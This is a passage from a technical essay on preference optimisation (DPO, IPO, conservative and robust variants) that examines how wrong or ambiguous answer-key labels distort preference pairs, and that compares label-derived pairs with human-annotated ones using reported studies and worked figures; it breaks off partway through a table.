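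Asadi and colleagues constrain the two answers' probabilities jointly. One version keeps the sum of their logarithms at its reference value, so one probability can rise only if the other falls. In practice, they add any deviation from that value to the loss as a penalty. The next table shows these losses applied to the opening example, with illustrative settings and β = 0.1. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

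| Loss | Before training | Right answer gains | Right answer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| DPO plus SFT term, α = 1 | 2.996 | 1.278 | 3.580 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 5 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.603 | 0.696 |
| DPO plus log-sum penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.676 | 0.954 |

All four remedies give the bad outcome a higher loss than no training, but DPO-Positive does this least reliably. If the right answer's probability stays at 0.05 but the rejected answer's falls further, from 0.03 to 0.001, the DPO-Positive loss drops to 0.587, almost as low as in the good outcome.

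A drawback of the constraint is that it limits how far training can separate the two answers. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, so under a strict constraint the rejected answer's probability can at most halve. The margin then can't exceed 1.39, however bad the rejected answer is. This also caps the model's confidence, but the cap depends on the starting probabilities rather than on how reliable the label is. Asadi and colleagues report better scores with the constraint than with DPO alone on a chat benchmark, using models of up to 13 billion parameters.

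*BPO* (2025) instead uses the gradient from only one answer in the pair at a time. It uses the chosen answer's gradient if that answer has gained too little relative to the rejected answer's fall, and the rejected answer's gradient otherwise.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by filtering the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Effective filtering therefore discards at least 85% of the pairs, which is easier to accept when a script can make more than when annotators have to.

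### Giving the margin a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer to one-sided preferences is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's ever-falling curve with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\text{margin} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here τ takes the role of β. With τ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises above that, which pushes larger margins back down. If two answers start at even odds, the preferred one ends at 99.3% with τ = 0.1, 73% with τ = 0.5, and 62% with τ = 1, while DPO's target is 100% in every case.

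The fixed target can be too small for hard questions. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target must outweigh the reference model's bias on every pair. If that model favours the wrong answer by 100 to 1, a margin of 1 reduces the odds only to 37 to 1. Making the right answer more likely requires a margin above 4.6, which means a τ below about 0.11, but that τ also allows large shifts on easy questions.

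Equal targets also conflict on an ordered scale. If the pairs "2 over 3" and "3 over 4" each have a target of 1, levels 2 and 4 end up 2 apart. Adding "2 over 4" with the same target reduces that gap to 1.33, even though the extra pair should strengthen the preference. This follows from a result of Fisch and colleagues. A developer who uses IPO with ordinal labels would need to set larger targets for larger distances or use only adjacent pairs.

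IPO does not prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far each moves from the reference model. Both outcomes in the opening example have a margin of 2.30, so their IPO losses are identical. Razin and colleagues found displacement under IPO.

Soft labels set a finite target within DPO itself. Conservative DPO treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

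$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta \cdot \text{margin}) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})$$

The gradient vanishes when σ(β · margin) reaches 1 − ε, which happens at a margin of 5.9 if ε is 5% and β is 0.5. If the answer key has known errors, the developer can set ε to the error rate. With a clean key, ε only limits how far training widens the margin, and the developer has to choose its value. Like IPO, this loss depends only on the margin, so it does not prevent displacement.

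*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that conservative DPO did poorly when most labels were only modestly confident. A 50% label pushes the probability ratio of the two answers back to its value under the reference model, even when both answers are good. The paper instead multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, where p is the label's confidence, so a 50% pair has no effect. But with any p above 50%, the margin again has no limit, and limiting it is the main benefit of soft labels for pairs built from an answer key.

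Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then use its reward differences as the target margin for each pair. On a dataset of helpful chat answers, their best version beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, while DPO beat it in 64.2%, a small gain for the work of training an ensemble of reward models. The gains were clearer on summaries, when the training pairs were biased toward short ones.

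### Stopping early

The easiest precaution is to stop training before either problem becomes serious. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the probability of the chosen answers rises and then falls, as in the six-word example. The loss alone would not reveal this fall, but DPO already computes the probabilities, so a developer can track them on held-out pairs with little extra computation and stop near the peak.

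No single stopping point suits every pair. Fisch and colleagues note that pairs with similar answers deteriorate sooner, so stopping in time for them leaves more distinct pairs undertrained. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from its equivalence to RLHF, but Hu and colleagues prove that the two solutions need not match once training is limited in ways such as early stopping. In that case, β alone no longer determines how close the model stays to the reference model, which also depends on the learning rate and number of steps.

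## When the ground truth is a poor choice of preferred answer

Answer keys contain mistakes, and even a correct entry can be a bad chosen answer, for example when the model has given the same answer in different words. A program that builds pairs by rule can't detect either problem and makes the ground truth the chosen answer anyway.

### Wrong labels

Suppose someone copying the answer key for the quadratic equation entered option B, x = 2 and x = −7, instead of A. The program then creates the pairs "B over A", "B over C" and "B over D". In the first pair, the right answer is the rejected one, and in the other two, both answers are wrong.

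Errors affect several percent of the questions in some widely used sets. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic test questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across sets. About half of the removed questions had a wrong answer in the key, 12% had several correct options, and 9% had none.

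Errors can be much more common in harder material. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to challenge the strongest models. They passed only 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some corrections were to the question or the worked solution, so not every corrected item had a wrong label. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the checked examples from two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic.

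A single wrong label can also spread to many examples. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors in newer benchmarks to older question sets, whose wrong labels had passed unchanged into many generated variants. Similarly, a developer who writes extra distractors for a mislabeled question repeats the wrong label in each new preference pair.

### Why mining mistakes concentrates wrong labels

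If a developer builds distractor pairs from every question and 5% of the answer key is wrong, 5% of the pairs have a wrong chosen answer. The rate is far higher for own-error pairs, because they come only from questions where the model's answer differs from the key, and wrong labels cause a disproportionate number of those differences.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong label, and a model answers each question once. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time on both correctly labeled and mislabeled questions, and that its mistakes never match a wrong label. Its answers then differ from the labels on 190 of the 950 correctly labeled questions and on all 50 mislabeled ones. On 40 of those 50, the model is right, so a right answer becomes the rejected answer in the pair. On the other 10, both answers in the pair are wrong.

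| Model's accuracy | Disagreements with the key | Pairs that reject a right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 145 | 45 | 31% |
| 95% | about 97 | about 47 | 49% |
| 99% | about 59 | about 49 | 83% |

With a for the model's accuracy and e for the share of wrong labels, the last column is

$$\frac{a\,e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

As the model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors. An answer key that is accurate enough for the first round of training on the model's own errors can therefore be harmful by the fourth.

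The result depends more on some assumptions than on others. If half of the model's mistakes on wrongly labeled questions matched the label, the share at 80% accuracy would still be 17%. But wrongly labeled questions may be harder or less clear than the rest. If the 95% model were right on only half of them, the share would fall from 49% to 26%. SFT on the same key may also have taught the model some of the wrong labels. If it reproduces half of them, the share is 33%, and the 25 it reproduces can't be found by looking for disagreements.

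The share of pairs that come from wrongly labeled questions also depends on the sampling method. With eight independent samples per question and one pair from every question that has at least one apparent mistake, the share at 95% accuracy is only 13%, because more correctly labeled questions contribute a real mistake. But models often repeat the same answer, so the real share would be higher. Sampling the chosen answer from the model too, as Pang and colleagues did, removes wrongly labeled questions under these assumptions, because no sample matches the label. In practice, some samples do match false labels, as Rao and colleagues found when they searched through 16 samples for a match.

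*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this concentration on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset whose 50,000 validation images people have since relabeled. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The figure was 28% among the quarter of images that one classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. These numbers imply that the single classifier disagreed with only about 63% of the wrong labels. The assumption that mistakes never match a wrong label therefore fails here, probably because the classifier had learned some of the same errors from its own training labels.

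Medical exam questions show a similar pattern. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve language models on 3,076 questions, then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit some of the answer keys without seeing the twelve models' answers. A problem with a key counted only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, agreed.

| Questions | Keys audited | Keys with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 |
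| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |

No clinician has confirmed these judgments. Of the 107 questions that every model missed, 48 came from MedMCQA, the exam collection that had seemed an easy source of preference pairs.

### Several acceptable answers

Only 19 of those 65 problem keys were plainly wrong or outdated. Another 22 had an equally defensible alternative, and the remaining 24 belonged to ambiguous or flawed questions. One question asks whether, based on a study's summary, counting a woman's ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than her age and hormone level do. The options are "yes", "no" and "maybe". The key is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". The choice depends on how much weight a reader gives to the study's qualifications.

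Mining mistakes also collects these cases. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, a further 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. If a photo shows a desk with a lamp on it and the label is "desk", a classifier that answers "lamp" counts as wrong. Only 11% of the missed images were the hard cases a developer hopes to find, with a single object, a correct label, and no classifier that named anything in the picture.

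If two options are acceptable, the developer should drop the pair that ranks one above the other. Pairs that rank either of them above a clearly wrong option are still useful.

### Right answers in different words

Checking free-text answers can introduce mistakes beyond those in the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the twelve models 2,576 of the questions without their options, and a judge model compared the free-text answers with the key. The judge accepted about half of the 30,912 answers, but only 3,892 of those it accepted matched the key word for word. An exact-match program would therefore have rejected nearly 12,000 right answers, about 44% of all the answers it rejected.

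This is close to a worst case, because SFT on a dataset's answers would make a model use their wording more often. Still, the judge seems reliable enough for the comparison, because an independent veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts and called the other borderline.

In one example, the question asks for a tool used in gene editing, the labeled answer is "CRISPR", and the model answers "CRISPR-Cas9". An exact-match check would mark the model wrong and create a pair that prefers "CRISPR" to "CRISPR-Cas9". At best, this pair trains the model to copy the dataset's wording, and at worst it causes displacement, making both names less likely.

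Counting the words an answer shares with the key only partly separates accepted answers from rejected ones. With rare words weighted more heavily, accepted answers contained an average of 71% of the words in the key, compared with 21% for rejected answers. But in a random pair of one accepted and one rejected answer, the accepted one has the higher overlap only 84% of the time, so any threshold would let some wrong answers through and reject some right ones.

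### Correct references that are worse answers

For the quadratic equation, the answer key gives only "x = −2, x = 7". A model might explain every step clearly but get the last sign wrong. The pair ranks the bare key above this explanation, so it trains the model to get the sign right but also to stop explaining. With a method such as SPIN, which doesn't check samples for correctness, even a flawless explanation becomes the rejected answer.

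Land and Bikel found a similar problem in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Some of its items pair a deliberately short answer with a detailed one that contains a planted error, and the short answer is always labelled as preferred. If the error is minor, the detailed answer can still be better.

Pan and colleagues found that a weak chosen answer can lower chat quality. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) report in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that poor answers in the dataset hurt DPO more than they hurt RLHF with a separate reward model.

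But Geng and colleagues' results show that a reference answer can be weaker than the model's usual answers and still help, as long as it is better than the rejected answer it is paired with.

### Labels that record a majority

Some labels record only the most common answer among annotators. In VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, ten people answered each question, and for some questions fewer than half of them gave the official answer. Guo found that these disputed labels become more common among the questions that models fail, at nearly the rate predicted from the wrong labels in ImageNet. Selecting questions that models fail therefore yields more questions that people disagree on, as well as more wrong labels.

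More careful labeling doesn't always settle whether a label is correct. Two separate human relabelings of ImageNet agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right.

On a contested question of opinion, the label can hide an almost even split. In the earlier survey example, 45% of people gave one answer and 42% gave the opposite one. Marking the first as preferred and the second as rejected treats the second as a mistake, and DPO sets no limit on how far to widen the gap between their probabilities. If the dataset keeps the votes, they imply a much smaller change. With β at 0.5, the Bradley-Terry target multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by (45/42)², or about 1.15.

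### What reversed pairs do to DPO

Researchers usually study label noise by reversing some pairs on purpose. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 chat comparisons, with up to 30% of them reversed at random. The table gives each model's win rate, in percent, against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unreversed data, so 50 means the two are equally good.

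| Loss | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Ordinary DPO gets steadily worse. Conservative DPO, which treats every label as wrong with probability ε, did worse still, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true share of reversed pairs. rDPO also needs that share, but uses it to subtract the expected effect of the reversed pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

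$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_c \text{ over } y_r) - \varepsilon\,L(y_r \text{ over } y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where each L is the DPO loss for the pair in that order. In the earlier illustration, an 80% accurate model gives an ε of about one sixth, and rDPO takes 1.25 times the ordinary loss minus 0.25 times the reversed one. At 95% accuracy it takes 20 times the first minus 19 times the second. The correction is right on average, but with multipliers that large, chance differences between pairs would swamp the signal.

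The two corrections also affect the gradient in opposite ways. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *When Human Preferences Flip* that conservative DPO subtracts ε from a pair's weight, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). Conservative DPO therefore pushes the margin back down once it grows large, but rDPO keeps pushing it up, which makes the overconfidence of one-sided labels worse.

RW-DPO instead estimates a reliability w for each pair. If p is the model's probability that the chosen answer is better, the probability of the recorded label becomes

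$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, with w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and with w = 0 the loss reverses the pair. Training keeps w at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO also uses the model's margin, but mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reverse order.

Finding the reversed pairs is probably not the main reason both methods look immune to noise in the table. They beat ordinary DPO even when no pairs are reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance, and RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. The judge, a Skywork reward model, was also a questionable choice because it agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time in Land and Bikel's tests, compared with 38% for other reward models.

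Real errors aren't random, so Xu and colleagues made the chance of reversing a pair depend on features such as length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO's win rate against the SFT model was 62.9% with 20% of pairs reversed and 56.1% with 40%. At the same two rates, conservative DPO scored 64.5% and 56.1%, and rDPO scored 59.8% and 55.9%, so neither simple correction reliably helped. Their own loss, which learns to predict reversals from such features, reached 65.1% and 68.5%.

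Their most worrying result comes from a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different sources. Reversing 10% of its pairs cut a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 87% to 34%. Pairs built from a model's own errors have the same structure when the dataset supplies every chosen answer. The model was small and its win rates were erratic at other noise levels, so the exact size of the drop means little.

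None of these experiments tested errors in the answer key, which may be harder to handle. In every own-error pair, the model gave the rejected answer, so a loss that flags conflict between the model and the label will flag hard questions as well as wrong labels.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, avoid estimating which labels are wrong. Their loss, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that the chosen answer is better. Once the model favours the chosen answer, it replaces q with the more pessimistic value

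$$q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

or with zero if that is higher, where ρ sets the degree of caution. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the result is 0.67, so training aims for a smaller margin. But with q = 1 the square root is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. A program that treats the answer key as certain therefore gets no protection until someone supplies a measure of doubt. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO-PRO beat ordinary DPO under heavy noise, though every method got worse as noise increased.

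### Filters and their blind spots

Developers can also remove suspect pairs before training. The simplest filter drops a pair when a reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. In the illustration with a 95% accurate model, the rejected answer is right in 49% of pairs. If the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time, filtering lowers that share to about 20% but also removes a fifth of the good pairs. At 60%, which is plausible on questions where a strong model's answer differs from the label, 39% of the remaining pairs are still bad.

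Reward models are also poorly suited to filtering these pairs. Across 114 models, Land and Bikel found that reward models did relatively well on preference tests and relatively poorly on factual multiple-choice questions, though the differences were modest. A reward model used as a filter may discard a terse right answer because the wrong one reads better.

Filtered DPO, from Morimura and colleagues, instead compares each pair's chosen answer with a new answer from the current model. Before each pass through the data, the model answers every prompt again, and the program discards a pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one. Morimura and colleagues report better results on two chat datasets. But the filter ignores the rejected answer, so it would also discard many of the weak pairs that Geng and colleagues' models learned from.

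Morimura and colleagues focus on the chosen answer in each pair because they consider it less serious to reject a good answer by mistake. A model can usually phrase a good chat response in many other ways. That argument doesn't apply to exam questions, where the rejected answer may be the only right one.

Another approach is to compare the key with several models' answers. If the models agree on a different answer, the key is suspect. Land and Bikel refine this by checking whether stronger models are more or less likely than weaker ones to match the label. If they are less likely, the label is probably wrong. Of the 200 labels this method ranked as most suspect, 95% were wrong according to a consensus of strong models. Counting disagreements among the ten best models did almost as well, at 91.5%, so a developer doesn't need all 114 models.

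Agreement among models doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. At least eight of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models chose the same non-key answer on 94 questions, but the audit upheld the key on 35 of them. Dropping all 94 would have discarded some of the hardest valid questions. Models can also agree with a key that is wrong. The audit found no errors in 60 questions on which all twelve models matched the key, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5%.

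People can recheck the disagreements instead. In the illustration with the 95% model, they would review about 97 questions rather than 1,000 and catch all 50 wrong labels. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, used this approach on answers that one system gave confidently but the key marked wrong. Its overall error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed a random sample.

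This blind spot matters less for own-error pairs than for SFT and distractor pairs, which use every label. When the model's answer matches a wrong label, the question produces no own-error pair.

Reviewers need to be able to reject both answers. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 disagreements in which many of the errors were the annotators', but in a few cases a third answer was correct. Swapping the two answers in those cases would have replaced one wrong chosen answer with another. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found that earlier attempts to improve multiple-choice tests, for example with new distractors, fixed the intended problem but added other flaws. Where experts can't settle the answer, as with more than a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam, the safest choice is to drop the question.

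### Correct is not the same as preferred

Even a perfect answer key contains no information about tone, caution or usefulness, so it could not rank the two correct free-text answers to the quadratic equation in the opening example.

In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models sort nearly 60,000 chat comparisons by the main difference between the answers: safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, reasoning, helpfulness or style. An answer key covers factual accuracy and the outcome of reasoning, but little of the rest. The researchers then set β separately for each pair, based on the size of the difference and the three models' confidence in it. This improved length-adjusted win rates for two of the four models they trained, compared with using a single tuned β for all pairs.

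Preference labels have the opposite weakness, because a judge can reward an answer that reads well but is false. Land and Bikel examined one item about business etiquette in Japan. The answer marked as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the other gives sound advice on punctuality and formal titles. They attribute the label to an older automatic judge that favoured longer answers.

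Caution is especially hard to express in an answer key. One of the medical questions asks whether the Barthel index, a score for how well patients manage everyday activities, is enough on its own to measure recovery from a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". A doctor would probably want to know what the study measured and which patients it included, but the format allows only "yes", "no" or "maybe".

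## Label-derived and human-annotated pairs compared

A pair derived from an answer key records only whether each answer matches the recorded solution. A human-annotated pair records an overall impression, in which the annotator weighs correctness against clarity and tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that people's preference scores covered most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. How assertive an answer sounded also skewed people's sense of how many factual errors it contained. On a factual question, a pair from an accurate key is therefore probably a more reliable guide to which answer is correct than a quick human comparison.

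Human-annotated pairs cost much more than label-derived pairs, which a rule can build for almost nothing once someone has paid for the labels. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports a cost of $720, or 36 cents each, for 2,000 comparisons by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT cost $100, or a fifth of a cent each. At 36 cents, 100,000 human comparisons would cost $36,000, and getting three opinions on each would cost $108,000. These are 2024 prices for brief judgments by crowd workers, and specialists cost more.

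Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, still treat human labels as much more expensive than extra model answers. They propose sampling many answers to each prompt and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that also process images, used human annotation because its researchers thought current models missed fine visual detail. They acknowledged that human annotation is hard to scale because of its cost.

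### How often annotators agree

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, people agreed with one another on 67.5% of comparisons, and ChatGPT agreed with them on 66.5%. Those averages include comparisons between answers to different prompts, which is an unusual task. When both answers were to the same prompt, people agreed with one another on 69% of summary comparisons and 70% of chat comparisons, while ChatGPT agreed with them on 63% and 72%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model used, is long out of date, so the human figures are more useful.

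An agreement rate of 70% says something about single labels. Suppose each pair has one better answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 70% when p is about 0.82. On this assumption, a single annotator would get 18% of pairs wrong, the majority of three would get 9% wrong, and the majority of five 5%. For comparison, the estimate for wrong labels in the knowledge test MMLU was 6.49%. But the calculation counts every difference of taste as a mistake. If some people want short answers and others want long ones, no number of extra votes will reveal the "right" preference.

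Annotators' preferences also depend on how they are asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings, where annotators score each answer separately, with rankings, where they see two answers together. The two methods produced contradictory preferences for up to 60% of the feedback. Ties probably explain part of this, since people ranked the two answers as equal in 31% of pairs and gave them equal ratings in 41%.

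A rule has none of this noise, though its mistakes are harder to average out.

Disagreement among annotators could be useful to developers, but they often have no record of it. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the vast majority of preference datasets as of 2024 either used one rater or released only the combined label. With only a combined label, ordinary DPO treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*.

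Their method first estimates how reliable each annotator is. It guesses the true preference for each pair from the votes, measures how often each annotator matches those guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then gives each pair a weight based on how strongly the reliable annotators agree:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right]$$

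Here H is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With five equally reliable annotators and λ = 0.5, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98, a 4–1 vote 0.75, and a 3–2 vote 0.53. An evenly split pair still gets a weight of 0.5. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods, but the weights only slow the training on disputed pairs. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so the target for a 3–2 pair is still an unlimited margin.

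### What audits of open datasets found

Several teams have checked preference datasets with reward models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to score both answers in every pair of five widely used datasets. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. These four include HelpSteer, where people scored the answers, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. The fifth contains only programming tasks, and its chosen answers scored higher more often, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot.

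It doesn't follow that 20–30% of the recorded preferences are wrong. Let e be the share of pairs in the wrong order and a the reward model's accuracy, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. The two then agree on a share of pairs equal to

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

When a reward model agrees with a dataset on 75% of pairs, the share of pairs in the wrong order depends on the reward model's accuracy. That share could be zero if the model is right 75% of the time, but would be 14% if it is right 85% of the time and 25% if it is always right. Two people agree on only about 70% of pairs, so another annotator would agree with the dataset roughly as often as the reward model does.

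A better test is whether acting on the audit improves training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, using DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some methods removed suspect pairs and others reversed them. The next table gives the average score a separate reward model assigned to the trained models' answers. HH-RLHF contains human comparisons of chat answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

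| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Only removal by majority vote improved the score on all four datasets. Five of the methods for spotting suspect pairs were tested with both removal and reversal, and removal did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons, probably because many suspect pairs are already in the right order. If 60% of them are in the wrong order, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong, while removing them leaves none. The evaluation somewhat favours the reward-model filters, because another reward model produced the scores.

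Djuhera and colleagues also improved results by filtering. They combined pairs from all five datasets, kept mostly those with clear prompts and a preferred answer that also got the higher reward-model score, and added extra examples for underrepresented tasks. The result was 30% smaller than the full Tülu 3 data but raised a Llama model's average over 14 tests to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for Tülu 3. A simpler filter, without the extra examples, reached 54.2, so checking the order of the pairs accounts for only part of the gain.

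### Human-written options and the model's own errors

Parikh and colleagues used their 1,434 mathematics questions to make the closest direct comparison of two ways to build pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to write the distractor that follows from a teacher's description of a mistake and to describe the mistake that leads to a given distractor.

One question asks for 130% of 40, and one described mistake is taking 13% instead, which gives 5.2. The chosen answer is then 5.2 in both kinds of pair, but the rejected answer differs:

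- **Pairs from human-written options** reject another distractor for the same question, such as 170, which a pupil gets by adding the two numbers.
- **Own-error pairs** reject something that the model wrote when given the mistake, such as 12.

Neither set contains a human comparison. People wrote the options and the descriptions, and a rule paired them. The result therefore shows how two sources of rejected answers compare, but not whether an annotator's judgment would have been more useful than either.

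Parikh and colleagues kept the number of pairs similar by sampling only three distractors and three error descriptions per training example in each pass. Both methods had the same training budget and could use the same techniques for stabilising DPO. The table gives average scores over five data splits. A distractor counted as correct only if it matched the human-written one exactly, while GPT-4o-mini judged whether an error description meant the same as the teacher's.

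| Training | Distractors | Error descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.76% | 46.68% |
| DiVERT, the best earlier method | 45.64% | 47.72% |
| DPO on human-written options | 51.44% | 57.02% |
| DPO on own errors | 51.56% | 57.18% |

Training on either kind of pair beats SFT by almost 7 points on distractors and more than 10 on error descriptions. The two kinds differ from each other by 0.12 and 0.16 points, or about one answer per test set. In the own-error method, a program decides which outputs to reject by comparing them with the human-written text, so the paper's description of the method as working without ground-truth labels is misleading.

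The tie also depends on how the researchers stabilised training. Without precautions, the model's error descriptions grew longer and more convoluted with each pass. One question says that 3/7 of a group are boys and asks for the ratio of boys to girls. The model described the mistake in one short sentence after the first pass, but by the third it wrote two rambling sentences, the second of which made little sense.

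The researchers tried four remedies: DPO-Positive, an added SFT loss (here called RPO), and two schedules that alternate between SFT and DPO, switching either after every batch or after every full pass through the data.

| Remedy | Distractors, human-written options | Distractors, own errors | Descriptions, human-written options | Descriptions, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.68 | 47.98 | 53.96 | 49.34 |
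| DPO-Positive | 47.80 | 49.38 | 52.74 | 49.44 |
| RPO | 49.14 | 49.60 | 52.44 | 49.66 |
| Alternate every batch | 49.66 | 50.84 | 55.74 | 57.18 |
| Alternate every pass | 51.44 | 51.56 | 57.02 | 56.64 |

For distractors, pairs built from the model's own errors scored slightly higher than human-written pairs in every row. For error descriptions, the human-written pairs did better in four of five rows, and by 4.6 points when training had no remedy. The own-error method caught up only when training alternated, which raised its score by as much as 7.8 points. The headline results use whichever schedule scored best for each method and task. If both methods had alternated after every pass, the human-written pairs would have led on error descriptions by 0.4 points.

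Pairs built from the model's own errors may have done badly on descriptions at first because exact matching rejects every paraphrase of a teacher's sentence. Regular returns to SFT could repair some of that damage. However, results got worse when the researchers had GPT-4o-mini decide which descriptions matched, so wrongly rejected paraphrases can't fully explain the poor results unless GPT-4o-mini also judged the matches poorly.

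There is some reason to doubt GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Two people with teaching experience rated descriptions for 40 questions as consistent with the distractor, partly consistent or inconsistent. On descriptions from the model trained on its own errors, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.56 for one rater and 0.31 for the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.81 for teacher-written descriptions, 0.59 for the own-error model's and 0.40 for the SFT model's. The raters didn't see descriptions from the model trained on human-written options, so only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts support the tie on that task.

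The two raters agreed least on the descriptions teachers wrote, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.74 for those from the own-error model. Parikh and colleagues think the teachers' descriptions were harder to judge because they were more general. Kappa also tends to be low when most items get the same rating, which may have contributed here because most of the teachers' descriptions got good ratings.

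### The same answers with different rankings

To isolate the value of a human preference, a researcher has to keep the prompts and both answers fixed and change only who ranks the answers. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared human and GPT-4o rankings this way, using about 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 93,000 from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from.

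| Who ranked the training pairs | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
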